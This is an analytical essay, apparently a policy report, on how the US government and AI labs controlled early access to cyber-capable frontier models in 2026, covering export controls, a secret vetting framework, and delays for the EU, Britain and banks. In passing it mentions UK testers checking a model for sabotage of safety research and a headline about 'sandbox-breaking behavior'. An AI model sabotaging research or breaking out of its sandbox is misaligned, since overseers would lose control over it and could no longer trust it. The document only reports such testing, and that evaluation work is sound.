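It is unclear how much the government actually decided. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the procedure as sending names and receiving feedback. The article also says that customers needed government clearance, but it names no company that officials turned down. If officials accepted every name, OpenAI chose the users and the government supervised. But the government could have influenced the choice without refusing anyone, if OpenAI left out companies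 it expected officials to reject.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export-control directive, after the launch | Request, before the launch |
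| Users during the limit | Nobody at first, then more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| End of the limit | About 1 July, for Fable 5 | 9 July |
| Length | About 19 days | 13 days |

### Gold Eagle

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities like the one in the order. That week, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government was now dictating who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. According to the report, the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit approval, and one source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that approval. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*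 summarises the report and the denial.

Under the order, a clearinghouse coordinates scans, checks flaws and distributes patches, while the selection of trusted partners belongs to a separate framework that was still unfinished in July. The two tasks overlap, since a body that decides which flaws matter most will have opinions about who should look for them. But if CNBC's sources were right, officials had combined the two tasks before any rules for choosing partners existed.

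The official's denial also does not fully contradict CNBC's story, because someone can approve a list of early users without approving a model's release. OpenAI had gone through roughly that procedure a few weeks earlier.

### The August framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with leading technology companies. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* and in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

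According to Axios, a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The last two conditions are not clearly defined. During the 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

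The framework does not restrict open models after release. This is a large gap because the defenders' head start will probably end once an open model has strong hacking skills. Officials have a practical excuse, since nobody can recall a released open model, but they could have asked American developers to submit open models for testing before release.

Axios could not learn who counts as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, with rules almost nobody outside the administration understood. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by then a left-right coalition had asked the White House to publish the framework, and smaller and open-source developers had mostly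 missed the preview. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to share information about it.

### From the accord to December

On 29 September Trump announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their technology. He told reporters that the companies understood "that they have to self-police", and that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation in any case, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Trump called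 it "morally binding".

The administration's AI task force met six of the companies on 3 December, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and agreed dates with them. The companies are to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments cover how labs control their models and don't settle who gets a model first.

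By December the labs' ordinary programmes no longer fitted CNBC's description very well. Anthropic's two-day target for the simplest applications leaves little time for Washington to check each name, and OpenAI does not list government approval among its factors for Daybreak. Anthropic openly involves the government only in its top tier. Because the framework is unpublished, it is unclear whether the government withdrew from choosing most users after the summer or concentrated on models that are not yet on sale.

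### Why a voluntary request is hard to refuse

A lab that receives a request from the White House has to think about what officials could do next. In 2026, officials had at least four ways to pressure a lab.

Export controls are the government's strongest tool for controlling access. US law restricts who may receive certain technologies, and letting a foreigner use a controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as an escalation in the use of these rules against frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A lab with millions of users cannot easily check their nationalities, so in practice a ban on foreign users cuts off everyone.

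A simple calculation shows why the threat works even if officials rarely carry it out. Let $D$ be the cost of accepting a delay, $L$ the cost of an order to withdraw the model, and $p$ the chance that refusing will bring on such an order. Accepting is cheaper when

$$pL > D.$$

OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days and Anthropic's suspension about 19. If a day of either cost the same, a lab would agree to a delay when it put the risk of suspension, $p$, above 13/19, or 68 percent. But losing a model that customers depend on does much more damage than launching one late. If each day of suspension cost three times as much as a day of delay, a figure invented for illustration, the threshold would fall to 23 percent. Two weeks after Anthropic's suspension, a lab could easily have put the risk higher than that.

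Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has since made the threat explicit. He is a vice chair of the White House task force and is responsible for its relations with the labs. In an October interview with The Information, summarised by Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and recalled that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, the controls would be used if labs failed to cooperate with the government, which is a wider ground than a model being dangerous.

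OpenAI did not agree only out of fear, however. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

#### The government as a customer

Procurement works more slowly. Tillipman argues that the clause against licences can be sincere, because federal buying power can have the same effect as a licence requirement. An agency that wants an AI system could give extra points to bidders whose models have been through the government's review. The review would be voluntary, but a bidder that skipped it may lose the contract. The agency could later make the review a minimum requirement.

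FedRAMP, a security standard for cloud services, similarly began as guidance to agencies. It became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress later put it into law. Such conditions can also affect a lab that sells nothing to the government if a federal contractor uses a product that includes its model.

Within days of the June order, Trump also told defence and intelligence agencies to end, where lawful, their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. A lab can refuse all this and do without federal customers, but the contractors it supplies would also be hurt.

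#### The Pentagon's label

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that quarrelling with the government can hurt an AI company's business. After the two disagreed over a contract and the military use of Anthropic's models, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March. The label marks a supplier as a danger to military systems and puts pressure on defence contractors. The whole federal government was also told to stop using Anthropic's technology.

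Anthropic went to court, and by June it had won a temporary block on both the label and the wider ban, Tillipman reports, though litigation continued. The ruling gave Anthropic limited help because the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, and Michael said in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion.

Other agencies have been less hostile than the Pentagon and went on testing and using Mythos. Anthropic also listed successfully on the stock market without the Pentagon's goodwill. Losing contracts is painful, but a lab can survive it, whereas an order that affects every customer is much more serious.

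#### An objection without an order

In May, the White House also held up the wider Mythos rollout without using any formal power, by opposing it, partly over computing capacity. Informal objections like this are easy for officials to make, because they have no decision to defend in public, and hard for companies to challenge, because there is no formal decision to appeal.

The labs have some power too, because the government wants American AI to stay ahead of China's and each restriction works against that. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model on the day of CNBC's report about Gold Eagle. The model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the United States would lose the race if it tied itself up in rules. The industry had already won a shorter access window in May, and both summer limits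 ended within three weeks.

### Why the government might need a role

Other people bear most of the damage if a lab gives access to the wrong user. If a criminal's front company gets a strong hacking tool, the lab might lose some reputation, but a hospital it has never dealt with might lose its records. The lab also knows less than the government about foreign spies and criminal groups. An intelligence agency might recognise a dangerous applicant that would pass any identity check, although it could not always tell the lab the reason for its suspicion.

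The government also needs early access to defend its own systems, since its agencies run old software. The May draft of the order already included access before public release so that the government and trusted partners could find and patch vulnerabilities. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations called the final order a good start and wanted stronger policy to follow.

Some critics think the order is too weak. A Just Security essay, separate from the one on chokepoints, argues that the order's main flaw is that it does not make the review mandatory, because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer who would rather stay out. The labs that cooperate now might stop, and a new competitor might never start. This is true of every voluntary scheme. The best reply is that a review with unclear standards would do more harm if it were compulsory.

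The labs accept a government role in principle. Anthropic wrote in its June statement, while it was losing two products, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An OpenAI executive told Politico that no single lab should make such decisions alone, and OpenAI planned to press for mandatory evaluations. But OpenAI wrote of the limits on GPT-5.6 that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", since it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

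Both positions suit the companies, because a large lab can pass mandatory tests more easily than a small one. But they are hard to dismiss as self-serving, since both labs argued against a total ban on government interference when such a ban would have been convenient for them.

### Could officials play favourites?

Nothing in the order would reveal favouritism. It doesn't define trusted partners, the threshold is secret, and a company that officials reject has no appeal under the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes two hypothetical abuses. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one lab's model while approving one from a rival lab in which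 his family has invested.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also warns that any administration could punish a lab whose models it found "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation. No published threshold defines when a company has broken its commitments, and no agency is clearly responsible for judging that. Just Security notes that, a day after the order, a law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status. That is ordinary advice for a competitive grant, but it is more troubling when there are no published criteria, because applicants can then improve their chances only by improving their relationship with the agencies.

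The June suspension is the main evidence that this has already happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and Sacks had long accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation.

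The White House's general position is that companies decide. After GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that no permission "is required or granted", that testing is voluntary, and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the June order but not what happened to Fable 5, which Anthropic had decided to keep selling before the government overruled it.

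The second answer comes from Sacks, who says the controls had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Some of the facts support him. The warning came from Amazon, which had no obvious reason to harm a company it partly owns, and the controls ended within three weeks, after Anthropic's staff had worked with officials. The government then imposed similar limits on OpenAI, which had a much better relationship with it than Anthropic did.

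OpenAI still got gentler treatment. The government politely asked it to limit access to a short list of users, but gave Anthropic a few hours' notice and left it with no users. OpenAI had shown its model to officials for a month before the launch and then agreed to limits, which may explain the difference, but Anthropic had also worked with the government on Fable's safeguards before its release. I don't think the evidence establishes that the government was biased against Anthropic, but the procedure the government chose also leaves it unable to prove that it was impartial.

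### Is it a licence in practice?

Under a licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, someone can refuse, and acting without permission brings a legal penalty. The events of 2026 meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Episode | Must the lab ask first? | Can officials refuse? | Legal penalty for going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to a wider Mythos rollout, May | No | They delayed it | None known |
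| Order of 2 June | No | No | None |
| Directive of 12 June | Yes | Yes | Yes, under export law |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June and July | OpenAI agreed to | They gave feedback on names | None known |
| August framework | No, according to the White House | Unknown | None known |

Only the June directive meets all three, and it covered two models for less than three weeks. Critics who describe a licensing system are therefore making a claim about how that directive affected everything after it.

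The Center for American Progress makes that claim most strongly, arguing that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. It also sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other lab. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mostly to the secrecy, the lack of any statute, and this president's record of retaliation.

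*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, also describes a de facto licensing system. Conner wrote the Center for American Progress article too, so the two count as one opinion. The Lawfare article puts more weight on what is unknown, such as which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. These gaps make "system" a less accurate word, because a licensing regime normally has known conditions.

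Just Security's essay on chokepoints accepts that the order creates no licence, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. In its account, the labs are willing partners that gain the state's protection and a role in writing the rules, while newcomers have to catch up. The government gains control over who can use an important technology without having to pass a law.

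If the Center for American Progress is right, labs should cooperate reluctantly and complain, whereas if Just Security is right, they should be fairly content. Both labs complained about the limits imposed on them in June, which supports the Center's reading for individual releases. But both had welcomed the order itself, and OpenAI wanted compulsory evaluations, which supports Just Security's reading for the permanent framework. The labs seem to dislike surprises and to like a process they help design.

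The Just Security essay was written in the first days after the order and does not discuss the directive. Its argument that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme without a legal basis is less reassuring now, because export law provided a legal basis for the two models that mattered most.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, treats the framework as soft law because no enforceable penalty prevents a company from leaving it. As far as outsiders can tell, that describes the document accurately. It would not describe the practice well if Michael used export controls against a lab merely for declining to take part, and he has not yet had to show whether he would.

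## Which countries got access, and which had to wait?

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, and British government testers published their results on it six days later. Most foreign governments still had no access two months after the launch, when the June directive shut foreigners out of Anthropic's strongest models for less than three weeks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a Mythos model by 10 September, 156 days after the launch. Hardly anyone fears that ENISA would use it for attacks, so the five-month gap between the two agencies needs another explanation.

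### Who received what, and when

Before June, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to the American and British governments and to about 50 companies and other organisations, mainly American, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. On 2 June it promised to admit organisations in 15 more countries, which it did not name. The Financial Times named eleven of them: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic confirmed a twelfth, Australia. These twelve do not include Canada or any country in Africa or Latin America, though at least three of the 15 remain unnamed.

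| Country or body | Who | Date (2026) | Days after 7 April | Model and purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | 13 April | 6 | Mythos Preview, evaluation | Results published |
| UK | AISI | 25 July | 109 | Mythos 5, evaluation | Tests running |
| UK | AISI | Before 9 November | Under 216 | Model behind Mythos 5.2, evaluation | Tested before release |
| Japan | Three banks | Around mid-May | About 35 | Mythos, purpose unknown | Press report |
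| Germany, Japan, South Korea, India | Unnamed organisations | 2 June | 56 | Mythos Preview, defence | Promise, from a press report |
| Australia | Government and companies | 2 June | 56 | Mythos Preview, defence | Promise, confirmed by Anthropic |
| EU | ENISA | 10 September | 156 | Mythos 5, testing for defence | Confirmed by the Commission |
| EU | ENISA | By 10 September | 156 or fewer | OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed by the Commission |
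| India | Data Ingenious, a company | 9 November or later | 216 or more | Mythos 5.2 | Press report |
| US, for comparison | Public-sector security teams | 1 December | 238 | Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, defence | Announced by Anthropic |
| Canada | Nobody named | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not on the reported June list |
| Africa and Latin America | Nobody named | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not on the reported June list |

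Access was promised on 2 June, and the directive followed ten days later. The number of new members who had logged in by then is not public, so German and Korean organisations waited at least 56 days. Germany's row doesn't identify specific agencies because the Financial Times named only countries. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that leads the country's cyber defence, welcomed the decision to include the Australian government. In April, Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies without letting them use the model.

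Since October, a hospital in Nairobi or Bogotá may have been able to apply for access, if Anthropic sells its models there. But under Anthropic's early October criteria, the country's legal environment could count against the hospital. Without refusal figures, nobody outside the company can tell how often this rules out African or Latin American applicants.

### The EU's 156 days

In the week after the launch, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something from the talks about how the model worked, but had not been able to test it. ENISA declined to comment. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, was in regular contact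 with Anthropic but did not say whether it had access.

Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico that the limited launch had sidelined the EU. Anthropic would have had binding obligations in the EU if it had put Mythos on the market there. However, EU guidelines also cover some models that a company uses only internally, for instance when a service it sells in the EU depends on them.

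The EU pressed harder in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission its latest model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials reportedly travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate (heise online, *Anthropic opens Mythos*). On the weekend of 30–31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

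An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency still had no active access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the two sides had to agree on a framework for "secure access" on the European side.

After the directive, Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, kept Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off, Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. If the ENISA official was right, the agency lost an offer of access, not a working account. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive as naming only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could perhaps have given ENISA the older preview. But Anthropic had just lost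 two products in a dispute with officials, and it had good reason not to risk relying on the directive's exact wording.

The controls ended around 1 July, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, after what Bloomberg called months of wrangling over the type and scope of access (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, and the Commission said ENISA would not have access to it.

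TNW contrasts the five months ENISA waited for Mythos with the week or so it waited for GPT-6 Astra after that model's release on 3 September. The comparison is a bit unfair to Anthropic, because anyone can buy Astra with its standard safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a better comparison, because OpenAI reserves it for approved customers. ENISA received that model before it received Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

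Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the safeguards were on, the agency would learn much less about what an attacker could do with a stolen copy. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA's access is for defensive use only.

#### Since September

Since Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October, ENISA has presumably been able to apply for newer versions of Mythos. As far as is publicly known, it had not received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 by early December. American public-sector teams, however, can now use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, the first region where approved customers may use it for work covered by US arms-export rules, according to unwire.hk.

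*EU cyber scores look healthy* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that ENISA's 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity kept the threat level at "substantial" and that the agency is still working out how to account for AI. The assessment can't show whether access helped, because it covers the two years to July, before ENISA had Mythos 5. The article also reports that 45 percent of surveyed IT service providers, which run systems for other organisations, took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. That weakens the case that access is Europe's main problem.

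### What AISI had that ENISA lacked

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. According to The Decoder, it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can pay above the standard rates. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch. The EU's AI Office had over 125 staff but had struggled to fill senior posts, and its hiring took so many months that candidates accepted other jobs.

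AISI had also tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and made its tests harder as the models improved, so it had a 32-step simulated attack ready when Mythos Preview arrived. The EU had to ask for a model first and then work out how to keep it secure and what to test. In return for giving AISI access, Anthropic got an outside measurement that supported its reason for a limited launch, from testers with no power to fine it. As part of what AISI calls "an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic", it also checked pre-release versions of Mythos Preview for signs that the model would sabotage safety research, so it probably had access before 7 April.

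The collaboration continued with the next model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that the system card includes AISI's results. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* dates one set of AISI's tests to 25 to 28 July. Techzine reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations, so either AISI had an exemption or the American limits had loosened by late July. ENISA was still waiting, with 47 days to go.

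However, the two agencies were asking for different kinds of access. AISI had evaluation access, which a lab can arrange with a few dozen specialists. ENISA was joining a programme for defenders, which had different terms. AISI's access did not give British hospitals and banks the model, though they did get earlier and better warnings.

### Britain's bad September

AISI's privileged position looked much less secure by the autumn. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations did get the model, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1*. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

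The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

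Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected something like this. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worried more about safety, since AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI would be one of the last testers labs dropped if they chose purely on skill.

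TNW suggested judging the matter by the next launch. AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, as OpenAI confirmed in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So the refusals were temporary, and McBride's prediction has not come true so far. No public reason was given for AISI's loss of access or its return. The refusals still support a complaint by Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, that an institute that depends on labs volunteering their models "has no teeth".

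### Three banks in Japan

Three Japanese banks got access to Mythos in May, after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor. Almost every other foreign organisation whose access is publicly known got it later.

The timing shows only that the meeting came first. The two politicians may not have discussed Mythos at all, and the banks may have applied weeks earlier. A Treasury secretary meets many foreign leaders, and Anthropic was preparing to admit about 150 organisations, so some were bound to get in shortly after a meeting by coincidence. If an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that diplomacy got the banks in, and thinks this order of events is twice as likely if it did than if it didn't, the estimate should rise to about 46 percent, with coincidence still slightly more likely.

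There is some reason to start higher than 30 percent. The White House was opposing a wider rollout of Mythos that spring, so an exception for three foreign banks would have been strange unless somebody in Washington was comfortable with it. But a large bank is also a sensible choice on security grounds, since millions of people depend on its systems. It would help to know when the banks applied, and whether similar banks in Seoul or Frankfurt applied in the same month and got no reply.

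### Does favouritism explain the waiting?

ENISA's wait is the best case for testing the charge of favouritism, because outsiders know most of its dates. The wait divides as follows, taking 30 May as the date of the offer and 1 July as the end of the controls.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 30 May | 53 | The EU asked for access and Anthropic made no offer |
| 30 May to 12 June | 13 | Talks on secure access |
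| 12 June to 1 July | 19 | US export controls |
| 1 July to 10 September | 71 | Mythos 5 back for US organisations first; talks on scope |

Security checks are a legitimate reason for delay, because stolen access could do real damage. They can explain some of the 103 days after the offer, but not the 53 days Anthropic took to make it, unless Anthropic had already judged ENISA's security inadequate, which nothing public suggests.

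Bloomberg's account suggests that ENISA and Anthropic disagreed over the scope of ENISA's access. Perhaps ENISA wanted to measure the model's dangers and Anthropic wanted to limit the agency to finding and fixing flaws. That is a guess, but it fits the limit to defensive use. Such disputes are ordinary bargaining, and AISI avoided one because it had settled its own terms long before.

American export rules are the most convincing explanation for the summer delay. Directly or through the US-first restart, they could account for up to 90 of the 156 days. The White House's objections in the spring may also have held up ENISA's offer, though it isn't known whether ENISA was on the list that officials opposed. Anthropic was obeying an order, which is hardly favouritism. But the government was sorting users by nationality, a crude measure of misuse risk when it separates an allied security agency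 from more than 100 American organisations. This is the strongest evidence of national favouritism in the episode, and it concerns Washington more than Anthropic. Officials could reply that they had only days to act and that nationality was the category available under export law, but that defends the first week better than the weeks that followed.

If Anthropic delayed access because it feared regulation, that would count as favouritism. RUSI says labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave them little encouragement in October when she said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (quoted in Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*). But the offer went to ENISA, not the AI Office, and within days Anthropic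 reportedly opened Glasswing to organisations in seven EU countries. OpenAI answers to the same regulator and still gave ENISA a restricted model. Britain, which has no comparable law, also lost access in September. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British rules about online speech, but offered no evidence that Anthropic cared about them.

Market size does not explain the order in which countries got access. The EU has about 450 million people, several times as many as Britain, but it waited far longer. Australia, with about a third of Germany's population, received its promise of access on the same day as the German organisations.

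Diplomacy may have influenced some of these decisions. The EU received its offer days after its officials reportedly went to San Francisco, and the Japanese banks got access after a meeting between governments. But the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. If lobbying did matter, it was unfair mainly to countries that can't send a delegation to California or get a meeting with the Treasury secretary, even when their power grids need the help more.

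### Looking for independence

European leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI labs at the G7 summit in June but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI. Three weeks later, the Commission published its own plan.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use the best models. It accepts that labs may have safety reasons for restricting access and objects mainly to the lack of published criteria. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are to write a blueprint for labs that sets out which kinds of European organisations should qualify, under what security conditions, and what the EU will do if a lab or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission is also considering buying access jointly with member states. The EU does not yet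 have its own equivalent of AISI, but a European centre for evaluating models is planned for 2027.

The plan creates no new legal duties, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, so a lab can ignore it. The EU's leverage comes from its market and the AI Act. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, fine their makers and order a model off the European market. Removing a model from the market makes little sense as a threat against a company that Europeans accuse of withholding it.

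The plan estimates that building a European rival would cost "hundreds of billions of euro", far more than the EU has offered. It lists €200 million for AI security research and €100 million for defence start-ups. Meta alone will spend about $125 billion on capital investment this year, according to The Record. The blueprint is much less ambitious than building a European frontier model, but it could help an electricity company next year. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model.

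European governments also want a say in the rules. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called on the EU to push for an international agreement on AI safety, and his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety is a matter for other regions (Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*). Hungary has proposed legally requiring frontier labs to have independent evaluators on site. If the labs' home government agreed, this would give Europe information about new models even when European companies can't use them.

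RUSI expects restrictions like these to push poorer countries towards open-weight models and national projects. It lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa and Sarvam in South Asia. The restrictions can't have caused all of these projects, since Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, two months before Mythos. A model for local languages is also not a substitute for one that finds flaws in operating systems. But these projects train engineers, whom a country also needs to make use of Mythos.

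Chinese companies may gain more than any of the national projects. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A ministry that chooses an open Chinese model depends on a foreign company for the next version, but it keeps the copy it has whatever Beijing or Washington decides, an assurance ENISA did not have in June.

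## Which firms gained an advantage, and is it unfair?

A company that gets a cyber-capable model before its rivals may improve its security and also win customers. Banking is the best industry for judging how much this matters, because large banks from different countries compete for the same clients and their regulators argued publicly about who should have Mythos.

### How the banks got in

Anthropic named only one bank, JPMorganChase, when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks and encouraged them to run Mythos against their systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The officials did not describe any specific threat. Regulators class every bank at that meeting as systemically important, meaning its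 failure could destabilize the financial system. Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model. One source told Reuters that Bank of America had been part of Glasswing from the start.

European banks had a much slower spring.

| Date (2026) | Banks or financial firms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | JPMorganChase | Named as a launch partner |
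| 7 April | Bank of America | In Glasswing, according to one source |
| By 13 April | Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley | Testing Mythos, according to press reports |
| 16 April | British banks | Anthropic expects to admit them within a week |
| Around mid-May | Three Japanese banks | Access, according to a press report |
| 29 May | British banks | Still no access, says the Bank of England's governor |
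| Early June | Nine British banks | OpenAI gives them GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 4 June | Euroclear, a Belgian firm that settles securities trades | Confirms that it will get Mythos |
| 14 July | Large British banks | Still no access to Mythos and no date for it |

In April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, forecast in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) that British banks would get the model within a week. The large ones were still waiting 89 days later. Belgian firms did better. Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euroclear was due to get the model, as was SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. Both serve many banks, so they fit Anthropic's preference for places where one repair protects many people.

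Anthropic does not seem to have been the main obstacle to British access. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said in late May that the company was willing to share its models on a trial basis, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. The White House was resisting a wider rollout that spring, and the export controls followed on 12 June. Four days later, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that officials saw "zero chance" of a British exemption.

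Harriet Rees, a British bank executive who advises the government on AI, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that by July only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, most of them the local operations of American lenders. An American bank's London office and Lloyds face the same criminals and answer to the same British regulators, so security need cannot explain the difference. Anthropic could say that it had already vetted the American parent companies, whose offices share systems. That explains why the London offices got access quickly, but it is a poor reason for leaving Lloyds out for three months.

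### Should every bank have had it?

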